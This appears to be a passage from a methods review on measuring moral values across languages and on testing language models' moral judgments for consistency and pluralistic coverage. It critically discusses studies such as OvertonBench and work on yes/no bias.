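Some researchers think these tests reject good measures. In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue that much of the failure comes from the arithmetic of scales with fixed ends rather than from people understanding the items differently. On a scale from 1 to 5, answers with an average of $m$ can have a variance of at most $(5-m)(m-1)$. The maximum is 4 for a country that averages 3, but only 0.76 for one that averages 4.8. Where nearly everyone picks the top answer, the items have little variation to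 share, so the loadings can change even if everyone reads the items the same way.

*Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (Rudnev, 2016) includes a reply from Welzel, who objects that researchers discard measures whose items aren't consistent enough with each other, even when those measures are strongly linked to their expected correlates. He would rather judge a measure by whether it predicts what it should.

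Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, consider several of these arguments conceptually and statistically wrong. One dispute is about what a value score is. In the usual model, a person's loyalty causes their answers to the questions about loyalty, so those answers should correlate. In the model Welzel and colleagues prefer, the score combines its parts as a cost-of-living index combines rent and food, and the parts needn't correlate. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, stood by their criticism and offered a mathematical proof of the arithmetic effect.

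The arithmetic effect is real, but it doesn't make the scores comparable. When answers bunch at the end of a scale, they also hide differences in averages, though statistical models for ordered answers can account for this. Correlations with other variables are good evidence for comparing relationships within countries but weak evidence for comparing averages. If a habit of agreeing adds 0.4 to everybody's loyalty score in one country, every correlation within that country stays the same. If the habit is more common in poorer countries, it will even create a correlation between loyalty and poverty across countries.

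Whether a measure appears equivalent across groups can also depend on the test. *Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups* examined a short questionnaire on whether people see good and evil as actual forces. Tests that required exactly equal parameters gave marginal support for partial metric invariance. A test that tolerated small differences supported partial scalar invariance for five items, which is enough to compare averages. Researchers can avoid arguing over thresholds by recalculating the difference between groups without the most inconsistent items. If Egypt still scores far above Ireland on purity, the conclusion doesn't depend on those items.

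### Translated posts with English labels

Most texts with moral labels are in English, so translating them is a cheap way to build a classifier for another language. Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, used a Claude model to translate about 50,000 posts from the Twitter and Reddit moral foundations corpora into Polish, for around $200. Each translation kept the label of the English original. Skórski trained simple classifiers on the English and Polish versions and compared their AUC.

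The Polish versions did almost as well. The largest loss was for authority, where AUC fell from 0.801 to 0.785 on Reddit and from 0.837 to 0.818 on Twitter. Losses for the other foundations ranged from 0.001 to 0.014. Scores can also be similar because the classifier fails in both languages. On tweets from hate speech research, the AUC for care was 0.506 in English and 0.510 in Polish, both close to chance.

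The study is good evidence that Polish translations keep the cues that predict the original annotators' labels. It can't show that Polish readers would assign those labels, because the AUC is calculated without their judgments and would be the same if they disagreed with half the labels. Skórski acknowledges that measuring such disagreement would require new labels from Polish speakers, but attributes the gap for authority to how people express authority in Polish. The posts are translations of English ones, so a simpler explanation is that the translation lost something or that the software represents Polish text less well.

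A category can also fit the target culture badly even if every sentence is translated accurately. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* compares moral dilemmas from Reddit with dilemmas from a Chinese collection. Authority behaved inconsistently between the two, apparently because the Reddit posts were mostly about family conflicts and the Chinese ones about institutions. The researchers split the category into family authority, based on Confucian filial piety (*xiào*), and institutional authority, based on *zhōng*. The split consistently improved predictions of moral verdicts. However, they translate *zhōng* as "institutional loyalty", so they classify as authority a concept that English speakers might classify as loyalty. The promise to the grandfather in the dog post raises the same problem. A Chinese annotator could reasonably see it as filial piety and might find the English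 manual's choice between loyalty and authority arbitrary.

Translated corpora also cover only the topics that English speakers posted about. If Polish speakers often moralise about something that rarely comes up on American Reddit, neither the posts nor the categories will include it.

### Model judgments in several languages

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open language models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Three of their four benchmarks were translations. For the fourth, UniMoral, people had judged dilemmas in each of the six languages, so translation couldn't affect the labels. The models matched these local judgments best in English, with an F1 of 0.75, and worst in Hindi, with 0.32. The F1 was 0.47 in Arabic, 0.57 in Russian, 0.62 in Chinese and 0.63 in Spanish.

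This rules out translation as the main reason for the English advantage, but it doesn't show that the models apply English-speaking morality to Hindi dilemmas. If a task has two equally common answers, a model that always gives the same one gets a weighted F1 of 0.33. The Hindi score could therefore mean that the models handled the task poorly in Hindi, whatever their moral outlook. Label quality may also differ between languages. To interpret the scores, readers need to know how well an individual Hindi speaker matches the Hindi majority.

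Farid and colleagues also found little connection between the models' choices and the moral values of the annotators who labelled the dilemmas. Care, for example, didn't significantly predict the models' choices in any of the six languages. That result is hard to interpret without knowing whether the annotators' values predicted their own choices.

To find moral language in the models' reasoning, the researchers translated an English moral word list into the other languages. Hindi reasoning had consistently weaker moral signals. The models may have used less moral language in Hindi, or the translated list may have missed more of it, as in the example where recall fell from 80% to 50%. The study did a better job of checking the language model it used to score which ethical theories the reasoning drew on. An expert checked 20 of that model's answers in English and 20 in Hindi. The average error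 was 0.07 in English and 0.14 in Hindi, so the finding that only Hindi reasoning relied most on duty rests on the less accurate scores.

In all these tests, the language of the dilemma and the language of the model's reasoning changed together. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* separated them by testing nine models on every combination of English or Chinese for the dilemma and for the reasoning the models were told to do. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of people the models blamed by 7.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 points for changing the dilemma's language. On the Chinese dilemmas, the shifts were 6.9 and 3.3 points.

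However, for most of the nine models, changing the language of the dilemma reversed about as many individual verdicts as changing the language of reasoning, or more. The reversals caused by the dilemma's language must have gone in both directions and largely cancelled out, whereas reasoning in Chinese tended to make the models more lenient. A team that compared only the overall share of blame would miss many of the reversals. The cause of the leniency is uncertain. The Chinese reasoning was only about a quarter as long, and telling models to apply English moral standards while answering in Chinese reduced the effect without removing it.

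The language a model reasons in can affect how it labels posts. If it reasons in Polish about Polish posts and in English about English ones, a difference in the results may come from the reasoning language rather than the posts. A team should therefore measure the model's error rates with the same combinations of post language and reasoning language that it will use on the full collection.

Some researchers give language models the human questionnaires directly. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (Aksoy, 2024) compared four models with people in eight languages using the revised moral foundations questionnaire. It describes the questionnaire as invariant across populations and doesn't mention the exception for purity. Invariance between groups of people also doesn't extend to models. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) gave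 six models the original questionnaire in Norwegian, including two questions that detect careless respondents. Three models failed this check. Their average scores were close to human averages because they gave middling answers to the items regardless of their content.

### Checks for a multilingual project

The most informative check, and the most laborious, starts with local annotators who have not seen the English manual. They read a few hundred posts in their own language, sort them by moral concern, and write their own codebook. If they started with a translated manual, they would probably find whatever categories it contains. Researchers then compare the two codebooks. If both include loyalty but only one extends it to relatives, the researchers can compare loyalty to country and team across languages and report loyalty to family separately.

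Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, add a useful step before labelling. Their dataset, X-Value, has 4,750 questions and answers in 14 languages. Annotators first decide whether an issue is global or regional, and whether there is a recognised norm or several defensible views. If there is a norm, they check that the answer upholds it. If there isn't, they check that the answer doesn't leave out viewpoints and that it respects local laws and sensitivities. This makes the standard explicit, but "appropriate" can then mean different things in different languages. An answer defending gay rights might pass in one language and fail in another, so a model's scores in the two languages wouldn't measure the same ability.

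Anchor texts are carefully translated posts that annotators in every language label alongside posts in their own language. They show whether one group applies a label more readily than another. For example, Polish annotators might tag 30% of Polish posts as loyalty, while English-speaking annotators tag 20% of English posts. If the Polish group also tags more of the anchors, say 60% against 45%, at least part of the gap comes from the annotators. If both groups tag half the anchors, the posts probably differ. The anchors have to cover several kinds of loyalty, because the groups might agree on what counts as loyalty to a football team but not on what counts as loyalty to a grandfather. D3CODE used a similar design, in which people from every region rated the same comments.

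Bilingual annotators can show whether a difference in labels comes from the translation. Each person labels half the anchors in one language and half in the other, then switches the languages a few weeks later. If the same person sees loyalty in the English version of the dog post but not in the Polish one, the wording has probably changed the meaning. Atari and colleagues had bilingual researchers check their questionnaire translations, but labelling both versions is a stricter test than reading them for fluency. The team also needs annotators who speak only the local language, because bilingual people aren't typical of either population and experiments have found that moral judgments can shift when people use a foreign language.

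With enough anchors, a team can test each one for bias. It estimates how readily each annotator tags loyalty on the other anchors, which gives a score $\theta$, and fits

$$\log\frac{P(\text{tag})}{1-P(\text{tag})} = a + b\,\theta + c\,G + d\,\theta G$$

where $G$ is 0 for one language group and 1 for the other. If $c$ differs from zero, the groups treat this text differently even when their annotators are equally ready to tag loyalty in general, which corresponds to a difference in intercepts. If $d$ differs from zero, the text separates strict from generous annotators better in one group, which corresponds to a difference in loadings. Suppose that, among equally generous annotators, 70% in one group tag the dog post and 40% in the other. The team can leave this post out when it compares the groups' strictness. But if most posts about relatives show the same bias, it has found a difference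 in what loyalty means, and dropping those posts would hide it.

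## Testing whether value judgments are consistent

Language models often give different answers to what should be the same question. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, changing only the language of a Reddit dilemma reversed between 12% and 28% of verdicts, depending on the model. Rewording the question or reordering the options can also reverse verdicts within one language.

Consistency under such changes is a kind of reliability. It is easier to test in a model than in a person, because a model that keeps no memory between conversations can answer the same question hundreds of times. Most of these tests need no reference labels, so teams can use them even when people disagree about the right answer.

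| Test | What should stay fixed | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | The verdict, or the share of runs that give each verdict | The phrasing of the explanation |
| Paraphrase the case | The verdict and the main reasons | Which details the answer quotes |
| Reorder the options | The option the model picks | The letter or position of that option |
| Change the answer format | Which side the judgment favours | How strongly, and whether the model commits itself |
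| Swap an irrelevant detail | The verdict and the reasons | Names and places in the answer |
| Reverse the wording | The underlying judgment | "Yes" becomes "no" |
| Compare stated values with choices | Which value has priority in similar cases | The choice, if a case adds a stronger consideration |

### A worked test set

Suppose a team asks two invented models whether Anna did something wrong.

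| Version | Text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Anna promised to drive her neighbour to the airport, but she stayed at home and watched a film. | Wrong | Wrong |
| Paraphrase 1 | Anna gave her neighbour her word that she would drive him to the airport. She watched a film at home instead. | Wrong | Wrong |
| Paraphrase 2 | Instead of driving her neighbour to the airport as promised, Anna stayed in and watched a film. | Wrong | Wrong |
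| Paraphrase 3 | Anna watched a film at home. She had promised to drive her neighbour to the airport. | Wrong | Not wrong |
| New name | Fatima promised to drive her neighbour to the airport, but she stayed at home and watched a film. | Wrong | Wrong |
| Emergency | Anna promised to drive her neighbour to the airport, but she took her son to hospital with a broken arm. | Wrong | Not wrong |

Stability is the share of the four variants (three paraphrases and one name change) that get the same answer as the original. Model A scores 4 out of 4 and Model B scores 3 out of 4. Sensitivity is the share of relevant changes that move the answer in the expected direction. Model A scores 0 out of 1 and Model B scores 1 out of 1. Model A's answer never changes because it judges every case to be wrong.

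With many such cases, the two rates also show whether a model is answering at random. Suppose a model outputs "wrong" with probability $p$ regardless of the text. Among the cases where it labeled the original wrong, its stability is $p$ and its sensitivity is $1-p$, so the two add up to 100%. Only the amount above 100% is evidence that the model responds to the case. A model with 98% stability and 5% sensitivity exceeds 100% by 3 points, and a model with 92% stability and 70% sensitivity exceeds it by 62 points.

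The versions need careful wording. If a paraphrase added that the neighbour was counting on Anna, that would be a new reason to blame her, and a different answer could be fair.

In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) had eight models list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, with and without distracting material. The two lists for the same case had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated cases. Kilov and colleagues conclude that the moral content stayed stable, though they acknowledge that a model producing the same template every time would pass their test perfectly. Comparing against unrelated cases is also a weak test, because a list can lose an important feature and still resemble the original more than a list about another case does. Two lists for the same unchanged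 case would have made a better comparison.

### Rewording, retelling and changing the prompt

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models blamed the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or gave no verdict. The researchers then changed the posts or, for a smaller sample, the prompt.

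| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Small edits, such as a different trivial detail | 7.5% |
| An added sentence meant to sway the judge | 10.8% |
| Retelling from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions or answer options | 55.0% |

The paper treats the effect of small edits as within the models' ordinary noise, because three runs on an unchanged post failed to agree 8.3% of the time. But three runs have more chances to disagree than two. When three runs split two to one, two of the three possible pairs differ, so two single runs would disagree on about 5.5% of posts. Small edits therefore seem to have a slight effect of their own. The effect is clearest for GPT-4.1, which flipped 7.3% of its verdicts after small edits, although its three runs agreed on 96.1% of unchanged posts.

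Some flips in the table are reasonable. In one of the added sentences, the narrator admits to having reacted this way before, which is evidence about the narrator. A first-person account gives one side of a quarrel, so a judge might reasonably trust it less than a neutral one. The prompt changes add nothing about the case, so the flips they cause are better evidence of inconsistency. The 55.0% is less reliable, because another model had to sort free-form advice into the five categories. Two people who did the same sorting agreed with a kappa of only 0.57.

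Measured consistency also depends on which cases are tested. Changes to the post flipped 8.9% of verdicts when the model had originally blamed the other party and 54.0% when it had blamed nobody, so a team could make almost any model look consistent by testing it on clear-cut cases.

Small test sets can mislead too. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave matching verdicts on nine or ten of ten paraphrase pairs. Nine matches out of ten is compatible with a true match rate from about 60% to 98%. The study also varied demographic details in ten scenarios. DeepSeek-V3.1's inconsistency fell from 0.30 to 0.10 when it reasoned first, a difference of only two scenarios.

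### Option order and reversed questions

Researchers have long known that option order affects answers. The method released with MoralChoice in 2023 presents each dilemma in three question forms and both option orders, then averages the answers. Averaging gives a steadier estimate of the model's preference but hides how much the answers changed with the form of the question.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, measured those effects separately, using 20 dilemmas, ten models and 1.35 million answers. Some questions asked whether the model approved of an action, and others whether it opposed the action. Let $p_a$ be the probability that the model favours the action when the question says "approve", and $p_o$ the probability when it says "oppose". The bias is

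$$b = p_a - p_o$$

A consistent model has a bias of 0. A model that says "yes" to both questions favours the action in its first answer and rejects it in its second, so its bias is 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91, meaning it mostly said "no" to both. Huang also switched which answer came first, and attributed −0.70 of this bias to the word "no" and −0.21 to its position. However, fewer of this model's answers were usable than planned.

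GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning seemed nearly unbiased on yes/no questions, at −0.08. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, the model strongly preferred the affirmative verdict (0.42 on a scale where 1 is the maximum). A bias against the word "yes" may have cancelled out this preference in the yes/no questions.

The bias was largest where a model was nearly undecided, so a low score can mean either that the model is robust or that it was rarely close to undecided. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no bias, which is good evidence of robustness. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, so its low score is much weaker evidence.

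Free text avoids the answer labels. When models stated their decision in their own words, two other models agreed on 99.3% of the decisions they both classified. Within a typical model, the resulting verdicts correlated at 0.87 with its graded ratings of the same dilemmas. These results are not directly comparable with the 55.0% above, because Huang asked models to choose between two courses of action, whereas van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave them only the post. Teams that want a verdict in free text should therefore ask for one.

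### Changes that should move the answer

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* tested how 22 models' judgments changed when moral dilemmas included extra details. These details spelled out the benefits of breaking a rule, described suffering vividly, or made the person in need a relative. Most of these additions made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. In a survey of 132 people, the average shifts were 8 points for benefits, 11 for suffering and 12 for relatives, whereas most models responded most strongly to benefits.

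The study also found that models which agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift as people did. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B matched people on only 35% of the originals, but its shifts correlated with theirs at 0.52 for benefits and 0.61 for suffering. The evidence about any particular model is weak because the survey covered only 20 dilemmas. A correlation below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance, and with 22 models and three kinds of change, a few higher ones would be too.

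People may also disagree about whether a change should matter. Some think we owe more to our relatives, while others think a fair judge should ignore family ties. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) warns that moral irrelevance is subjective and depends on context. Almost everyone would accept Anna's emergency as an excuse, so it makes a better test than changing a stranger to a cousin.

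### Stated values and the advice a model gives

A model can answer questions about its values consistently and then give advice that doesn't match those answers. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested this with 4,941 requests for advice. For each request, the model first rated whether a reply should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values. It then wrote one reply directly and another after four steps of reasoning. Two versions of GPT-4.1 identified the values in each reply and whether the reply encouraged them. The score, shown here for 500 requests, is F1 averaged over the three ratings.

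| Model | Direct reply | Reply after reasoning | Random ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

Reasoning made the models' advice match their stated values less well in three of the four models. Rakshit and colleagues call this pseudo-deliberation, or reasoning that looks principled but doesn't bring the advice into line with those values. Unstable ratings are probably not the main cause of the mismatch. When the researchers reworded the rating question for GPT-4o-mini, 92% of its ratings matched the most common one.

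The scores probably exaggerate the gap, though. A reply that doesn't mention a value counts as neutral towards it, and a short reply can't promote every value the model endorsed. Averaging F1 over the three ratings exaggerates the gap further. Suppose a model's output labels benevolence as a value to encourage in all of 100 replies, and 70 of them encourage it. The F1 is 0.82 for "encourage" and 0 for the other two ratings, so the average is 0.27 despite a 70% match. This may help explain why GPT-4o scored poorly on benevolence and self-direction, which it often endorsed.

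That problem affects both kinds of reply, so it doesn't explain why reasoning lowered the score. But the scoring prompt also treats advice that weighs several options without favouring one as neutral. If reasoning made replies more balanced, the score would fall even if the model hadn't abandoned its values. GPT-4o also often mentioned power and achievement in its reasoning and then left them out of its reply. Rakshit and colleagues count this as suppression, but someone who considered status and decided that something else mattered more would do the same. A fairer test would ask the model beforehand which of two conflicting values should take priority, then check which one its advice follows.

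### Measuring consistency in place of correctness

In *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues review 45 datasets and criticise researchers for treating crowdworkers' answers as moral truth. They propose focusing on consistency and certainty instead. A model is semantically consistent if it gives the same verdict on every paraphrase of a case, and logically consistent if it follows whatever rule the prompt supplies. If the rule is never to break a promise, then someone who breaks one in an emergency acted wrongly, and a tester can score that answer without endorsing the rule. Certainty can refer to how much moral theories, or people, agree on a case. A model's own uncertainty shows in how much its answers vary or how often it avoids deciding. Clausen and colleagues accept that human judgments may be more suitable in some situations, such as when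 moral theories conflict.

If a case has one right answer, opposite verdicts on two wordings of it can't both be correct. A model that contradicts itself on 20% of paraphrase pairs can therefore be right at most 90% of the time. But consistency doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, since a model that never contradicts itself could be wrong every time.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, show that training can improve consistency without improving judgment. They trained a small Gemma 4 model to write moral arguments that the model itself rated highly. On ambiguous MoralChoice dilemmas, reversing the options changed 14.3% of its verdicts before training and 6.6% afterwards. But its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and the share of advice posts in which it accepted the user's framing rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. It still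 sided with whichever party told the story, at about the same rate as before (45.3% and 44.0%).

The last measure is a consistency test, so the experiment also shows that one kind of consistency can improve without another. The fable result is weaker evidence about moral judgment, because finding a fable's moral is partly reading comprehension and the drop was small. Still, the training halved the order effect without a clear gain on any of these measures, which is a good reason not to use the order effect as a proxy for correctness. A model can also become more stable for the wrong reason. Showing the untrained model four example answers cut its order effect to 2.1%, but it then called 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios impossible to resolve, up from 5.

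A biased judge can be perfectly consistent. Suppose a model always excuses managers who break promises to employees but never excuses employees who break promises to managers. It would pass every test that rewords the case, reorders the options or changes the names. Swapping the roles would reveal the pattern, but somebody first has to decide that rank shouldn't matter. A team therefore makes moral choices when it decides which changes a consistency test should treat as irrelevant.

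Requiring the same verdict every time can be unreasonable in close cases. Suppose Anna broke a promise by staying at home because she was exhausted after a night shift. Someone who cares about both promises and health might blame her one day and excuse her the next without making a mistake. If a model calls her wrong in 55% of runs whatever the wording, two runs will disagree 49.5% of the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45). A test with one run per paraphrase would make the model look severely inconsistent, even though the wording has no effect. It is better to run each wording many times and compare the shares of runs that call her wrong. If the share were 55% for one wording and 90% for another, that would be a real problem.

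There is a strong argument that people with the same problem should get the same answer when a model decides benefit claims or removes posts, because different verdicts mean unequal treatment. Someone who asks for personal advice may be better served by hearing that the choice is a close call. The model should then give the same main reasons on each side every time, even if it leans a different way.

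## Testing whether pluralistic answers cover the views people hold

A model can give the same reasons for each side every time and still leave out a view that many people hold. For example, a chatbot's answer about the dog post might never mention the view that the grandfather should have had a say. To notice this, a checker has to know what views people hold and how the answer was supposed to treat them.

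### Three targets for a pluralistic model

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable views on a question. A view counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. A steerable model answers faithfully from a specified perspective. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a particular population would.

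| Target | Question about the dog post | Evidence needed | How a good result can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Does the answer include every reasonable view? | Views collected from people, and a check of which ones the answer contains | The answer also lists views that nobody holds |
| Steerable | Can the model answer as someone who puts family duty first? | Answers from people who do put family duty first | The answer changes, but into a stereotype |
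| Distributional | If 70% of a population says "wrong", does the model say so in about 70% of runs? | A survey of that population | The total matches, but the shares for each group don't |

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, illustrate the problem in the last row with a made-up example. Two groups of equal size choose between options A and B. In one group 80% choose A, and in the other 20% do, so the overall split is 50/50. A model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. Its overall split is also 50/50, although it has reversed the two groups' preferences. The total variation distance measures the error:

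$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|$$

The distance is 0 for the whole population but 0.6 within each group, so a team that checked only the total would find a perfect match.

The distance can also be small when a model misses a view entirely. If people split 70/20/10 over three answers and a model predicts 70/30/0, the distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose.

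A test of steering should check whether a model's answers move closer to people's real answers, not only whether they change. Suppose 70% of a group would call giving up the dog wrong. A model says "wrong" in 50% of runs by default and in 95% when told to answer as a member of that group. The change is in the right direction but too large, so the model's distance from the group grows from 0.20 to 0.25. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions on which groups hardly differ, because a model that produces false differences there is stereotyping.

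Real text can also cover nearly all the views people hold without matching how common each one is. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, sorted sentences from 1,000 human reviews of each book into clusters, then checked how well other human reviews and model-written ones covered those clusters. With some prompts, some models covered nearly the whole range but still under-represented the rarer perspectives. The coverage was spread across many reviews, so any single review could still be one-sided.

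### How OvertonBench measures coverage

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked people whether they felt represented by a model's answer. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 15 political questions and 45 about everyday values, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. The 1,208 participants matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each participant considered three questions, so each question had about 60 participants.

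1. Participants write a short statement of their own view.
2. They read answers from eight language models and rate how far each represents their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
3. They vote "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.
4. An algorithm groups people who voted alike, and each group stands for one viewpoint.
5. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating of it is at least 4.

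If $W(x)$ is the set of viewpoints on question $x$, the coverage of model $M$'s answer is the share of them that it covers, and the OvertonScore is the average over all $n$ questions:

$$\text{coverage}(M,x)=\frac{1}{|W(x)|}\sum_{y\in W(x)}\mathbf 1[y \text{ is covered}],\qquad \text{OvertonScore}(M)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{coverage}(M,x_i)$$

Weighted coverage weights each viewpoint by the share of participants who hold it. On gun control, the algorithm found six viewpoints. The answer from OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, a call for stricter laws (about 61% of participants) and a mixed position that also affirmed gun rights (about 5%). Its coverage was 2/6 = 0.33, and its weighted coverage was about 0.66. The other seven models covered none.

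### Results for models from 2025

Adjusted for differences between questions, scores on the full benchmark ranged from 0.350 to 0.417, which the paper summarises as 0.35 to 0.41. The models dated from spring 2025 or earlier, so little can be inferred from the scores about current models. Only Gemma 3 27B differed significantly from the average, and the models' ranking varied by topic. The table shows five of the eight models.

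| Model | All 60 questions | 15 political questions | 45 questions on everyday values |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

DeepSeek V3 ranked last of eight models on politics and first on everyday values. In an earlier version of the study, with 100 people and 30 questions, o4-mini ranked first. The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide for a developer who wants a model for political questions.

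When the researchers counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it, the score rose to 0.687. A single answer might not be able to reach that score, because somebody who gave a 5 to an answer that argued only for their own side might give a 3 to one that also argued for the other. Using the highest of eight noisy averages for each group also inflates the pooled score.

The paper also compared coverage with an earlier study of how politically slanted people found the same models. Models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. Coverage and neutrality are different, because a bland answer can seem neutral while representing nobody's views. But the correlation is based on seven models, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.89 to 0.50. That is too uncertain to show that developers have to give up neutrality to gain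 coverage.

### Replacing the participants with a model judge

Repeating the study for every new model would be expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings on the political questions. For each prediction, they gave it the person's own statement and that person's ratings of other models' answers. Its average error was 0.66 points on the five-point scale, only slightly better than the 0.70 from averaging the person's other ratings.

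The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between scores based on the judge and scores based on people. This is much weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers replaced the human ratings with the judge's for only one model at a time. The other seven models kept their human ratings, so the two rankings had to be similar. A judge that put the eighth model at a random rank would reach 0.84 on average.

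The paper also gives each model's judge score and human score, and the rank correlation between the two is only 0.26. Most of the mismatch comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked first by the judge's scores and seventh by the human scores. Without it, the correlation is 0.68. The human scores are noisy too, so even a perfect judge wouldn't reproduce their order exactly. A developer could use the judge to discard very weak models, but not to decide which of two similar models represents people better.

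### What a covered viewpoint means

Asking people to rate how well an answer covers their own view can reveal unfair descriptions that a software search for the view would miss. Suppose an answer to the dog's owner says that some people keep promises at any cost because they can't think for themselves. The software will find the view that promises should be kept at any cost, but people who hold that view will give the answer a low rating.

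Still, feeling represented is different from being represented accurately. People may give a 5 to an answer because it sounds respectful or gives a more flattering reason for their view than their own. They may give a 2 to an answer that states their view correctly and then adds a strong objection. A team could ask participants to mark the sentence that states their view and correct it if needed. If they mark nothing or completely rewrite the sentence, a high rating is weak evidence of accuracy.

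The scoring rule is also a problem, because the paper defines a view as covered if most of its holders feel represented, but the benchmark uses their average rating. If six of ten holders give a 5 and four give a 1, most feel represented, but the average is 3.4, so the view doesn't count as covered.

Averaging also makes small groups more likely to count as covered by chance. Suppose that in every group, 26% of people would rate an answer 5, 34% would rate it 4, 22% 3, 10% 2 and 8% 1. The expected average is 3.6, which is below the threshold, but a group of one person would count as covered 60% of the time, a group of three 40% of the time, and a group of 36 only about 2% of the time.

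This may explain why seven of the eight models did worse on the weighted score than a hypothetical answer that covered only the largest group on each question (0.524). An average over more people is less noisy, so it is less likely to cross the threshold by chance, although Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings in large groups may be noisier. Larger groups gave slightly higher average ratings (a correlation of 0.25 with size), so the low weighted scores don't show that the models neglect majority views.

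On gay conversion therapy, the published shares imply that 61 people formed 13 groups, 11 of which had a single member. Three models covered only the other two groups, so their coverage was 2/13, or 0.15. Those two groups included 50 of the 61 people, which gave a weighted coverage of 0.82, a better description of how many participants the answers represented. Counting every view equally protects minorities, but a group of one may reflect only how one person happened to vote on about ten statements.

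The algorithm also affects how many viewpoints are counted. It found 3 on trans rights and 19 on firing government workers. Suppose an answer covers one of two viewpoints and scores 0.5. If the algorithm splits the covered viewpoint into three, the same answer covers three of four and scores 0.75, although nobody's opinion has changed.

The researchers defend the groups by pointing out that people approved of 85% of the statements they voted on from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. As with annotators grouped by how they label, part of this difference comes from grouping people by their votes, so a fairer check would use votes that weren't used to form the groups. The 49% also suggests that many of the viewpoints overlap.

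The viewpoints also depend on who took part. With 60 people per question, a view that 1% of Americans hold has a 55% chance of not appearing. Views common in other countries may also be missing, which matters for a question such as who should look after ageing parents. Wu and Bodhwani found no study that met their criteria for testing Overton coverage separately by country or demographic group. They propose asking several well-sampled groups the same question and recording which views each group considers defensible.

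### False balance

OvertonBench doesn't penalise an answer for including views that nobody holds. A model could therefore raise its score by listing everything that anyone might conceivably think, as long as people still found their own view in the list. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting validity next to coverage. If $H$ is the set of views that people support and $M$ is the set in the answer, then

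$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|M\cap H|}{|H|},\qquad \text{validity}=\frac{|M\cap H|}{|M|}$$

Suppose people hold four defensible views about giving up the dog. One answer presents three of them, while another presents all four and four others that nobody holds.

| | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Three supported views | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Four supported and four unsupported views | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Validity in this sense detects padding, but it isn't enough to prevent false balance, which means presenting positions as equally credible when the evidence or support for them is very unequal. Suppose three of 60 participants say the owner had no excuse because allergies are imaginary. They form a group, so their view enters $H$. An answer that gives this view the same weight as keeping a promise then gains coverage and loses no validity, even though the view rests on a false medical claim.

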